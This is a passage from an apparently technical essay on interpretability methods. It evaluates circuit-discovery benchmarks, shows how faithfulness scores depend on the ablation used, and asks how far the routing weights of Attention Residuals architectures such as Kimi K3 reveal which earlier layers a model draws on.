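Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with varying inputs first on average. The version that varies activations does slightly better in these columns but worse elsewhere, for example on the easier science questions with Llama (0.30 against 0.11).

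Patching gave odd results, given that the attribution methods only approximate it. It was best for GPT-2 but much worse than its approximations for Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are cut together. Tan and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of changing one connection can depend on another connection into the same component, so no list of separate edge scores can fully describe a circuit. ACDC, which did well in InterpBench, also uses real patches, but it tests each edge after removing the ones it has already rejected.

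Information Flow Routes recovered the known circuit about as well as EAP-IG, but its CMD was worse than random in three of the eleven combinations. This may be partly because the method also counts components that do the same thing for both prompts, which the benchmark does not count.

 

The choice of replacement value matters in a similar way. EAP scored 0.78 on the known circuit when it estimated the effect of replacing activations with averages, and 0.73 with values from the contrasting prompt. On GPT-2 the order was reversed, with a CMD (where lower is better) of 0.29 for averages and 0.03 for contrasting values. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark tests circuits with contrasting values. A method can therefore score well partly because it is built on the same assumptions as the test.

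CMD also depends little on how well small circuits perform, and those are the only ones a person can read. A method would score 0.03, the same as EAP on GPT-2, if its circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior with fewer than 3% of the edges and all of it with more.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, which come close to a direct test of triangulation. One team averaged the scores of three gradient-based methods and got a CMD of 0.07 for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, worse than the best of the three alone (0.05). Adding a fourth method, which learns which edges to prune, improved the CMD to 0.04. The differences are small, but combining methods helped in this case only when a different kind of method was included.

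Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This matched the best CMD for Qwen on the Mary and John sentences (0.01) but did worse than plain EAP for Llama on the multiple-choice questions (0.45 against 0.09). A third team scored whole paths instead of edges and got 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen on the same task. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

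The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a variable, such as the letter of the right answer. Researchers swap the supposed variable between two texts and check whether the output changes as predicted. On the easier science questions in Gemma 2, directions trained for this purpose succeeded 88% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for selected ordinary dimensions of the vector and 70% for selected sparse autoencoder features. In the competition, more flexible nonlinear methods did better still on some tasks, but Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may be able to find variables the model doesn't contain, which is also a problem with flexible probes.

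### How the score depends on the ablation

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John sentences kept 87% of the correct answer's lead. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured it again with small changes to the procedure. Scores were substantially higher when they cut individual edges outside the circuit instead of replacing whole components. Scores were lower when they used values from another sentence instead of averages, or ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which cut edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, and some other versions scored below 0%.

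The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

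*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that most studies test a circuit while keeping all of its components' outgoing connections, which can inflate the score because the components may use connections that the discovery method never identified.

A faithfulness score that changes with the procedure could still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of equal-sized circuits, made by swapping components in and out of published or built-in circuits. They counted a circuit as better if its answers matched the full model's more often on new prompts. They then checked which circuit had the higher faithfulness score, which measured how close its output probabilities were to the full model's.

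With outside signals replaced by values from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four language-model tasks. When the replacement values were zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs for the year-comparison sentences, and the circuit with the better score matched the model's performance less well by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Among circuits produced by discovery algorithms, the worse one scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even without zeros.

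Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which give the remaining components unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 cases, although they had selected these cases. Their standard isn't independent of ablation, since it also runs each circuit with values from other prompts. The result for zeros therefore shows that two kinds of ablation give different results, but doesn't by itself establish which is right.

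### Three methods that share an assumption

The compiled program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens is a clear example of misleading agreement. Its attention head needs each token's position to average only over the tokens up to the current one. That position comes directly from the input embedding, so the edge from the embedding to the head is a real route, and the model can't compute the fraction without it.

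Miller and colleagues tested three methods on this model. ACDC removes edges one by one, Subnetwork Probing learns a mask by gradient descent, and Head Importance Scoring uses a gradient approximation. All three leave this edge out, even though their algorithms are quite different.

All three agree because they replace a signal with its value from another text, or estimate the effect of doing so. Suppose the original text is "xacx" and the replacement comes from "aaxc". The head uses this edge only to get the letters' positions, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both texts, so the replacement changes nothing and the edge appears useless. Replacing the signal with zeros would delete the positions and show that the edge is essential.

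The three methods are right about which routes carry what differs between texts, and Miller and colleagues found that all three recover that circuit perfectly. They are wrong if the question is which earlier parts of the network the head draws on, because all three miss one. A fourth method with the same replacement rule would miss it too, but reading the head's input weights would reveal the connection without any replacement.

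If a false conclusion passes any one test a fifth of the time, it will pass three tests once in 125 times, provided the tests fail for unrelated reasons. When they all fail for the same reason, the second and third tests add nothing, and the conclusion still passes all three a fifth of the time. Software such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), which offers thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostics in one library, makes it easy to collect agreeing results, but researchers still have to work out which assumptions the algorithms share.

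Disagreement between two methods can also mislead, because each may have found a different part of the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that on the Mary and John task, different combinations of method and measure detect different subsets of the known heads, and none detects all of them.

### Several explanations that pass every test

Better methods might not be enough if more than one answer can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this with networks small enough that every candidate answer can be listed. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

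There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers searched the network for circuits, parts that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations. Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

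As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. In the second approach, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match.

These counts exaggerate the problem for routing. If either of two redundant paths is enough to produce the output, each path is a perfect circuit, and so are the two together. All three descriptions pass the test, but the model may use both paths, and recording each path's contribution would show whether it does. The many interpretations of what the neurons compute are harder to dismiss, because they assign different functions to the same activations.

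It's also unclear how far the result extends to language models. The paper reports 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but this is still a toy network. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. Language models do far more than four things, so their components may support fewer alternative explanations, though nobody has shown this. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of the problem, in which two circuits reproduce the same behaviour within a set tolerance but share few edges.

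### Narrowing the candidates

One reply, discussed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what a model does and helps people control it. That may satisfy an engineer, but it doesn't establish which earlier layer a later one relied on.

Further tests can still separate candidate explanations that have passed the same ones. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so no new input can separate two explanations that agree on all four, but a language model accepts an unlimited number of texts. Wang and colleagues went beyond their original sentences when they predicted that repeating "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small. A circuit that merely fitted those sentences need not have implied this. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a milder version of this check, since its private test set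 for this task uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

New prompts can be a demanding test for a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges on one variant of the Mary and John task, then tested them on other variants. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because the circuit barely worked on the kind of sentence it was found on, this result is weak evidence about whether good circuits transfer. But a circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain sentences, higher than the circuit found on the plain sentences themselves, so the circuit a method finds for a set of prompts may not be the best available for that set.

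Edits can distinguish between candidate explanations that predict different results. Kamath and colleagues changed "yellow" to "red" in selected heads, which reversed Claude's answer about the banana. This is stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy, because few other explanations would predict that particular answer. But all 159 matches in the XOR network correctly predicted the result of every swap, so more swaps of the same kind could not have ruled any of them out. An edit to a single direction can also take effect through a pathway that is normally dormant.

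## Architectures that compute an explicit weight for each earlier layer

An ordinary transformer adds together the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a coefficient of 1. Several newer architectures let these coefficients vary, and some compute them separately for each token. Attention Residuals (AttnRes) is the most direct version.

### How one sublayer gets its weights

AttnRes stores the embedding and the output of every sublayer as separate vectors instead of adding them up. With o0 for the embedding, the model forms the input to sublayer l in four steps:

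1. Divide each earlier output by its root mean square. The result is that output's *key*.
2. Multiply each key by a learned vector w(l), the sublayer's *query*, to get a score.
3. Apply a softmax to the scores to get the weights.
4. Multiply each original output, without the normalization, by its weight, and add up the results.

```
s(i) = w(l) · RMSNorm(o(i))
a(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(0)) + exp(s(1)) + ... + exp(s(l−1)))
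h(l) = a(0) o(0) + a(1) o(1) + ... + a(l−1) o(l−1)
```

Normalizing the keys stops an output from getting a high weight just because it is long. Take an invented model with two dimensions, in which the third sublayer has the query (0, 1) and three sources to draw on:

| Source | Vector | Key | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.65 | (0.65, 0.65) |
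| Sublayer 1 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.29 | (2.04, 0.29) |
| Sublayer 2 | (2, −14) | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.4 | 0.06 | (0.12, −0.82) |

The input to the third sublayer is the sum of the last column, (2.81, 0.12).

For another token, the second sublayer might produce (2, 14) instead. Its key becomes (0.2, 1.4), its score rises to 1.4 and its weight rises from 0.06 to 0.51. The query is still (0, 1) because it is a model parameter, fixed after training, so the weights differ between tokens only because the keys do. An ordinary attention head instead computes its query from the current token. In AttnRes, a high weight therefore means that a source lies in a direction to which this sublayer gives high weight in every text, rather than one selected for the current token.

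The Kimi Team also tested queries computed from the current state. These queries lowered the loss of a 32-sublayer model from 1.737 to 1.731. But they need an extra matrix for every sublayer and slow down text generation, so the standard design keeps the learned query. The team also tried giving different groups of dimensions their own weights, but this made the block version of the model slightly worse, so each source gets one weight for its whole vector.

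Training starts with every query at zero, so all the scores are 0 and all the weights are equal. The input is then the ordinary running sum divided by the number of sources. Each sublayer normalizes its input, so this division has practically no effect, and the model computes what an ordinary transformer with the same parameters would. Equal weights are therefore a natural baseline. With ten sources, giving each a weight of 0.1 reproduces the ordinary residual stream, and only a departure from 0.1 reflects something the model learned about routing.

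Yandex, the Russian company that trained *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, also multiplies each dimension of the key by a learned scale. Yandex notes in its report that this can bring back differences in the keys' lengths. Su (2026) shows in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* that the scale could mathematically be part of the query, but a researcher who computes the weights has to include it.

### Grouping sublayers into blocks

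Storing every output uses a lot of resources in a large model, mainly because the machines that hold different parts of it have to send each other all the stored vectors. Block AttnRes stores fewer vectors by adding up the outputs within each block, as an ordinary transformer does. It applies the softmax to the block totals.

The largest test model in *Attention Residuals* has 48 billion parameters and 54 sublayers, in nine blocks of six. With B1 for the total of the first block, B2 for the second and so on, its sublayers draw on these sources:

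```
Sublayer 1:    e
Sublayer 2:    e, o1
Sublayer 6:    e, o1+o2+o3+o4+o5
Sublayer 7:    e, B1
Sublayer 8:    e, B1, o7
Sublayer 12:   e, B1, o7+o8+o9+o10+o11
Sublayer 13:   e, B1, B2
...
Sublayer 54:   e, B1, B2, ..., B8, o49+o50+o51+o52+o53
Final output:  e, B1, B2, ..., B9
```

The last source in most rows is the *partial sum*, the running total of the sublayer's own block. It is the sublayer's only access to anything computed since the last complete block. A sublayer has at most ten sources: the embedding, eight complete blocks and the partial sum. The final output also has ten, the embedding and all nine blocks.

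Adding up the rows gives 325 weights per token, compared with 1,540 if the same model stored every output separately. Both are few enough to plot. The weights on partial sums need careful interpretation because the partial sum covers different outputs at each sublayer. At sublayer 8 it contains only the output of sublayer 7, while at sublayer 12 it contains five outputs. Sublayer 7 has no partial sum, so it can reach the output of sublayer 6 only through B1, which is the sum of six outputs.

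With a single block, the design is an ordinary residual stream except that the embedding has its own weight. With one sublayer per block, it is Full AttnRes, the version in the formulas above. In a 32-sublayer model, blocks of two, four and eight sublayers had losses close to 1.746, while blocks of 16 and 32 had higher losses. The Kimi Team chose about eight blocks per model because of hardware limits, and would consider smaller blocks or Full AttnRes as hardware improves.

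A model that is serving users may not store the routing weights. Because the queries are fixed, a fast implementation can process the completed blocks for all six sublayers of the next block at once, before any of them has run. It keeps only a weighted total and the figures needed to rescale it, then adds the partial sum later, which gives exactly the same result. A researcher who wants the individual weights can recompute them exactly from the saved sources and the queries, or run a simpler version of the code.

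### The depth mixing matrix

*Attention Residuals* compares AttnRes with other designs by writing the coefficients as a *depth mixing matrix*. Each row is a sublayer that receives an input, each column is an earlier output, and each entry is the number by which the model multiplies that output. For the first four sublayers of an ordinary transformer, every entry is 1:

```
        e    o1   o2   o3
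h(1)    1
h(2)    1    1
h(3)    1    1    1
h(4)    1    1    1    1
```

Full AttnRes puts a separate softmax weight in each place, and each row adds up to 1. Block AttnRes with blocks of two gives this, where each letter is a weight:

```
        e    o1   o2   o3
h(1)    1
h(2)    a    b
h(3)    c    d    d
h(4)    p    q    q    r
```

Once their block is complete, the outputs o1 and o2 share one weight, so they always have the same entry. In the third row, that entry is d, which counts only once toward the total, so c + d = 1.

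The matrix also shows how freely a design can vary its routing. *Highway networks*, an older design, replace the plain sum with a learned mixture of the running state and the newest output. In the simplest version, with one gate g(l) per sublayer,

```
h(l) = (1 − g(l)) h(l−1) + g(l) o(l−1)
```

The gates depend on the text, so the routing varies with it. But once o1 and o2 have both entered the state, every later sublayer receives them in the same ratio, g(2)(1 − g(3)) to g(3), because later gates can only shrink both by the same factor. In Full AttnRes, by contrast, sublayer 20 can rely mainly on o1 and sublayer 30 mainly on o2.

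*DenseFormer* (Pagliardini et al., 2024) gives every sublayer its own coefficient for each earlier output. Training sets these coefficients, which are then the same for every token. The coefficient matrix can be read directly from the model's parameters, but it can describe only a general preference. ELMo, the older language model from the probing experiments, combined its layers in a similar way, with a softmax over learned numbers.

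*MUDDFormer* (Xiao et al., 2025) computes its coefficients for each token with a small MLP. According to *Attention Residuals*, it does this for four separate streams. A researcher can therefore also read its weights directly, but must track several matrices instead of one.

*Hyper-connections* are harder to read. Instead of one residual stream, the model carries several in parallel. A sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and adds its output to each of them with a different strength, and the model also mixes the streams with each other at every step. All these numbers are available in a recorded run, but none of them is the coefficient of one sublayer's output in another's input. That coefficient is a product:

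```
weight of output i at sublayer l
   = (writing strengths of i) × (every mixing matrix in between) × (reading weights of l)
```

Suppose there are two streams, and a sublayer adds its output to them with strengths 1 and 0.5. At each later step, each stream keeps 80% of itself and takes 20% of the other. The output is then present with strengths 0.9 and 0.6 after one step, and 0.84 and 0.66 after two. If a later sublayer reads the first stream with weight 1 and the second with weight 0.5 at that point, it receives the output with an effective weight of 0.84 + 0.33 = 1.17. This calculation is exact and needs no intervention, but a researcher could not read the effective weight off a plot of the mixing matrices alone. In a deep model, the researcher has to multiply dozens of these matrices.

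| Design | Coefficient of an earlier output | Varies with the text? | Directly readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Always 1 | No | Yes, but it distinguishes nothing |
| DenseFormer | One learned number per pair of sublayers | No | Yes, from the parameters |
| Hyper-connections | Product of writing, mixing and reading weights | Yes | No, only after multiplying |
| MUDDFormer | Output of a small MLP, in four streams | Yes | Yes |
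| Full AttnRes | One softmax weight per output | Yes | Yes |
| Block AttnRes | One softmax weight per block | Yes | Yes, but only for whole blocks |

Hyper-connections matter in practice because they, like AttnRes, replace the residual stream in large models. DeepSeek V4 uses a constrained version of them, as Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The constraint makes each row and column of every mixing matrix add up to 1, as in the example. This keeps the long products stable but doesn't remove the need to compute them.

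### Patterns in the published weights

The Kimi Team's heatmaps show the weights in two versions of a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers, one with Full AttnRes and one with eight blocks. The model uses 436 million parameters per token and is far smaller in total size than the 48-billion-parameter model, so the patterns may not carry over to the larger model.

Each layer usually gives the most weight to its immediate predecessor. Exceptions include the fourth layer, which relies on early sources, and the last two layers of the block version, which use distant blocks. The embedding has a noticeable weight at every depth, especially in the inputs to attention sublayers. These inputs generally draw on a broad range of sources, while MLP inputs draw mostly on recent ones. The block version shows the same general pattern, with sharper contrasts between weights.

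The team considers this consistent with attention moving information across layers while MLPs work locally. That may be right, but the two kinds of sublayer alternate, so the output just before an MLP always comes from attention, and the output just before attention comes from an MLP or is the embedding. The same contrast would appear if the immediately preceding output got more weight when it came from attention than when it came from an MLP, regardless of which kind of sublayer received it. Comparing the weights that both kinds of sublayer put on the same older sources would help separate the two explanations.

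Every value in the heatmaps is an average over tokens. An average weight of 0.3 on the embedding could mean 0.3 for every token, or 0.9 for a third of them and zero for the rest. The model would use the embedding to the same degree for all text in the first case, but only for some text in the second.

This matters most for another of the team's observations, that some layers get a high weight whatever the input. They compare these layers to *attention sinks*, the tokens that ordinary attention heads attend to by default, such as the special token at the start of a text. The fixed queries make such sinks plausible. If a sublayer's output always has a large component in the same direction, its key barely changes, and a query aligned with that direction will always give it a high score. But the claim is that these weights vary little between inputs, and the heatmaps the team refers to show only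 averages.

The team's tests of alternative designs offer indirect evidence on how much the variation matters. An ordinary transformer had a loss of 1.766 and Full AttnRes 1.737. Replacing the queries and keys with fixed learned numbers gave 1.749, so more than half of the improvement came without any dependence on the text. Much of the gain from AttnRes may therefore come from a fixed pattern, which averages would show well. The result for DenseFormer, which also has fixed coefficients, suggests the opposite. Its loss was 1.767, no better than the ordinary transformer's, and the team takes this as a sign that dependence on the input is important. The two results are difficult to reconcile, and part of the reason could be that the designs scale their coefficients differently.

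Su measured how widely models spread their weights for each token, then averaged the results over tokens. He used the *effective number of sources*, which is the exponential of the weights' entropy. It is 1 if a single source has all the weight and 10 if ten sources have equal weights. For the weights 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06 in the invented example, it is about 2.2. He trained models with half a billion parameters and 48 sublayers, and measured the weights on about a million tokens of text. At the final output, Full AttnRes averaged 19.0 effective sources out of 49, and the version with eight blocks averaged 3.6 out of 9. For a typical token, then, the last step draws on several sources, although the softmax would allow it to pick out one.

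The spread also depends on how many of each source's dimensions are used to compute the scores. Su's own variant uses only some of them but still passes on the whole vector. With 64 of the 1,024 dimensions, the effective numbers rose to 36.9 and 5.5, and the losses were slightly lower than with standard AttnRes (2.960 against 2.972 with full routing, and 2.945 against 2.974 with eight blocks). Models of about the same quality can therefore have noticeably different routing weights, so a sharp pattern isn't evidence that the task requires one. The comparison between these settings rests on one training run for each.

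### Models that use AttnRes

Developers have adopted AttnRes for its performance. The Kimi Team estimates that Block AttnRes reaches the same loss as an ordinary transformer trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In the 48-billion-parameter model, it did better on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. It increased training time by less than 4% and text generation time by less than 2%. In Yandex's tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, loss fell by about 0.017 and scores on several reasoning and educational benchmarks rose by 3 to 5 points.

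Kimi K3, the largest model with this design, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It has 93 Transformer layers, or 186 sublayers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes seven blocks of 12 layers and a final block of 9, which agrees with Su's count of eight blocks and at most nine sources. A full block therefore sums the outputs of 24 sublayers, four times as many as in the 48-billion-parameter model. With this layout, K3 computes about 1,000 weights per token.

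This makes K3's visible routing rather coarse. The account of the blocks in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* implies that layer 90 receives layer 1's output only as part of a sum that also includes the outputs of the next 11 layers. A high weight on the first block therefore doesn't show which of its 24 sublayers mattered, and finding out requires the same methods as for an ordinary transformer. The article explains the idea of AttnRes by saying that layer 90 can read the raw output of layer 1, which is true of Full AttnRes but not of K3.

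Movement between tokens, the other half of a route, has also become harder to see in K3. In 69 of its 93 layers, the attention sublayer uses Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* explains that this kind of attention compresses everything it has processed into a state of fixed size instead of storing a key and a value for every token. These layers compute no separate softmax weight for each earlier token, so they have no ordinary attention pattern to print. A researcher could presumably recover an equivalent by multiplying out the updates to the state, much as with hyper-connections. The remaining 24 layers use a form of full attention, so their attention patterns are available.

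According to Raschka, Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. The main attention change he describes is in those 24 layers, which now select up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token instead of attending to the whole text. He mentions no change to AttnRes, so K3.1 Pro probably has the same kind of weights over depth.

AliceAI-Foundation is more practical to study than Kimi K3. It has 80 billion parameters, and Yandex released it under an open licence. In its announcement of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators. The 96 sublayers in AliceAI's main stack form 12 blocks of eight, so a sublayer has at most 13 sources, and each weight covers a third as many outputs as in K3. Of AliceAI's 48 attention sublayers, 36 use Kimi Delta Attention.

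Some facts about K3's routing can be learned without running the model, because the queries are part of the released parameters. Su examined the 186 queries that the model uses: 92 for attention inputs, 93 for MLP inputs and one for the final output. (The first attention sublayer needs none, since the embedding is its only source.) He applied the same entropy formula to the squared entries of each query to estimate how many of its 7,168 dimensions substantially influence the score. The estimate averaged 603 dimensions, or 8.4%, and was 112 for the final output's query. About 45% of the queries' entries were exactly zero when computed as in the released code, nearly always because the product of two very small numbers was too small for the number format.

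These figures describe how K3 scores its sources. They don't show which sources get the most weight, because even a query that depends on a single dimension gives equal weights if all the keys have the same value there. The 186 queries are fixed and span at most 186 of the 7,168 dimensions, so they limit which changes in the sources can affect the weights. A change orthogonal to all the queries can affect a source's score only by changing the vector's length, and so the divisor in the normalization.

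## What a routing weight measures and what it leaves out

### The case for reading the weights

The best reason to read routing weights directly is that they are the exact values the model multiplies by. One ordinary run gives every weight for every token, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each component it tests. A researcher can also change a single weight without changing the sources, which tests a route more precisely than deleting a layer.

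Ordinary attention patterns have helped researchers trace circuits because they show at a glance which earlier word a head draws on. Weights over depth could likewise show which earlier sublayer a sublayer draws on. A person can't read a sublayer's output the way they can read a word, but "sublayer 52 draws mostly on sublayer 18" can be correct and useful before anyone knows what sublayer 18 computes.

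Routing weights are much better for ruling out direct routes than for confirming them. If a source of ordinary length has a weight of 0.001, the sublayer received almost nothing from it directly. In an ordinary transformer, where the coefficient is always 1, ruling out the same route requires showing that the sublayer's input matrices map that output to nearly zero or that another output cancels it. A tiny weight doesn't rule out an indirect route, though, because a sublayer in between may have used the source and passed on the result.

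### From weight to use

In a small example, a sublayer has the query (0, 0.6) and two sources, A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 1). Normalizing the sources gives the keys (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). The scores are 0 and 0.85, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

| Source | Vector | Weight | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 0.3 | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 |
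| B | (0, 1) | 0.7 | (0, 0.7) | 0.7 |

The source with the smaller weight supplies more of the input. This can happen because the model normalizes the keys but not the vectors it adds up. If B were (0, 10), its weight would still be 0.7, but its contribution would be (0, 7).

*Attention Residuals* reports that removing the normalization of the keys raised the loss from 1.737 to 1.743 in Full AttnRes and from 1.746 to 1.750 in Block AttnRes. The Kimi Team considers normalization more important with blocks, because block totals add up many outputs and can differ greatly in length. For the same reason, Block AttnRes, the version that K3 uses, is probably where a ranking by weight is most likely to differ from a ranking by contribution.

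Contributions don't determine which source the sublayer uses either. If its input matrix responds only to the second coordinate, the sublayer takes 0.7 from B and nothing from A, even though A supplies more of the input. A sublayer that responded only to the first coordinate would take everything from A, with the same weights and contributions.

Even a source whose contribution the matrix maps to zero can affect the output, because the sublayer normalizes its input first. The input here is (1.2, 0.7), with a root mean square of 0.98, so the second coordinate becomes 0.71. Without A, the input is (0, 0.7) and the second coordinate becomes 1.41. A therefore halves B's contribution to the second coordinate, though it adds nothing to that coordinate itself.

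An ordinary transformer has known routing weights too, all equal to 1, and leaves the whole selection to the sublayers' own matrices. AttnRes adds a selection step before those matrices without removing them. Leaving the normalization aside, the matrix W that begins a sublayer receives

```
W h(l) = a(0) W e + a(1) W o1 + a(2) W o2 + ...
```

This is the same split as in an ordinary transformer, with a routing weight on each term. The weight scales a source's whole vector and can change from token to token, while W picks out directions within the vector and is the same for every token. Reading only the weights leaves out W, the other factor in the product, which takes only a matrix multiplication to include.

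The vector that supplies the content also determines its own weight, which *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) calls *address-content coupling*. One part of the vector can set the weight while the sublayer uses another part. In Su's proposed variant of AttnRes, for example, the scores depend on a compressed form of each source, but the model passes on the whole vector. A source could get a high weight because it contains something like an address label, even if the sublayer uses little of the rest.

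Softmax weights are also relative. A source's weight can rise from 0.2 to 0.4 because another source's score fell, even if the source itself hasn't changed. When the Kimi Team replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each source independently, the loss was slightly higher (1.741 against 1.737). With either function, only the ratios between weights matter, because the sublayer normalizes its input. A weight of 0.3 also means something different with two sources than with nine.

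One of the team's training experiments suggests that small weights can matter collectively. Their heatmaps show most of the weight on recent sources. But when they trained a 32-sublayer model that could use only the eight most recent outputs and the embedding, its loss was 1.764, barely better than the ordinary transformer's 1.766 and much worse than Full AttnRes's 1.737. The models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't measure what any distant source does in the full model. Still, it is evidence against reading the heatmaps as a ranking of importance.

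### Blocks, earlier steps and other tokens

In Block AttnRes, one weight applies to the sum of the outputs a block's sublayers have added, up to 24 of them in K3. Suppose a block has only two outputs, (5, 0) and (−5, 1). Their total is (0, 1), and a later sublayer gives it a weight of 0.7. This in effect multiplies each output by 0.7, so the first supplies (3.5, 0) and the second (−3.5, 0.7). Both outputs have the same weight, even though the second completely cancels the first.

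A block's routing weight doesn't distinguish between the sublayers in that block. To get each sublayer's exact contribution, a researcher can save the individual outputs during the run and multiply each by the block's weight. The block weights also help narrow the search for an important sublayer, in K3's case from 186 sublayers to the 24 in one block.

Each source also depends on the sources below it. A chain of high weights suggests a possible route, but multiplying the weights doesn't measure how much information flowed along it. Suppose the third sublayer gives weights of 0.1 to the embedding, 0.1 to the first sublayer and 0.8 to the second, and the second had given 0.3 to the embedding and 0.7 to the first. Adding the direct and indirect routes gives the first sublayer a total weight of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. This total assumes that the second sublayer passed on its input in the proportions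 it received, but its output is whatever its attention or MLP module computed. The first sublayer's output may have affected only whether the second wrote some fixed vector.

The weights also don't show movement between tokens, since the model computes them separately in each token's column. Any route that crosses columns involves at least two sets of weights. If an attention head copies something from "France" to "is", the routing weights at "France" help form the key and the value, while those at "is" help form the query. The later sublayer that uses the copied material has a third set, which shows how much of the attention sublayer's output it took in. Only the head's attention pattern, if the layer has one, shows the link between the two columns.

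### Separate outputs and running totals

In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) report that routing weights become almost uninformative in the deeper layers of a model. They trained a 28-layer model with about half a billion parameters and found that the largest weight in deep layers fell to roughly 0.2. They call this *routing collapse*. If it happened in every model with AttnRes, people could learn little from reading the weights in those layers.

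They attribute this to using running totals as sources. For example, a sublayer might mix the states e, e + o1 and e + o1 + o2 with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. All three states contain e, so its coefficient is 1. Two contain o1, so its coefficient is 0.8, and only the last contains o2, so its coefficient is 0.5. The state that introduced o2 has the largest weight, but o2 has the smallest coefficient. Equal weights reproduce the ordinary residual stream when the sources are separate outputs, but not here, where they give coefficients of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

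Deep in a network, neighbouring running totals are nearly the same vector because they differ by only one sublayer's output. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the 50th total to the 49th therefore changes the input by only a tenth of that output. The totals also have similar keys and so get similar scores. The softmax then spreads its weight widely, which makes it hard to tell from the weights which sublayer mattered.

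The Kimi Team's sources, however, are separate outputs or non-overlapping block totals. The partial sum is a running total within its block, but each sublayer receives only one version of it. Luo and colleagues believed that the original code wasn't public and wrote their own version, with running totals and periodic resets. At one billion parameters, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 31.76, compared with 29.70 for an ordinary transformer. The Kimi Team's versions outperformed the ordinary transformer at all five sizes they tested. In a later paper on splitting the routing weights, Luo and the same two colleagues define the sources as raw sublayer outputs, and a single set of weights then outperformed the ordinary transformer at all three sizes in their main comparison. The evidence for routing collapse thus concerns running totals, and there is no good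 reason to expect it in K3.

Their proposed alternative has much sharper weights, with the largest averaging 0.62 instead of 0.35. It uses separate outputs as sources, but it also keeps the ordinary running sum and adds the weighted mixture to it. In the version that treats every sublayer's output as a source, the total coefficient of an output is therefore 1 plus its weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.05 become coefficients of 1.6 and 1.05, which differ by a factor of about 1.5. In the Kimi Team's design, the same two weights would differ by a factor of 12, so a model whose heatmap has stronger contrasts can still be the less selective one.

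### Whether one weight per source is enough

Attention over tokens uses many heads, so different parts of a layer can draw on different tokens. AttnRes has only one set of routing weights for each sublayer. If the sublayer would do better with different mixtures for different purposes, the single set is a compromise, and part of the selection has to happen in the matrices, where it can't be read from the routing weights.

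The Kimi Team tested this by splitting the vectors into 16 slices and computing separate weights for each. The loss of Block AttnRes rose from 1.746 to 1.752. They concluded that the best mixture is largely the same across the vector, so a relevant output is relevant as a whole. This would support reading a single weight for each source.

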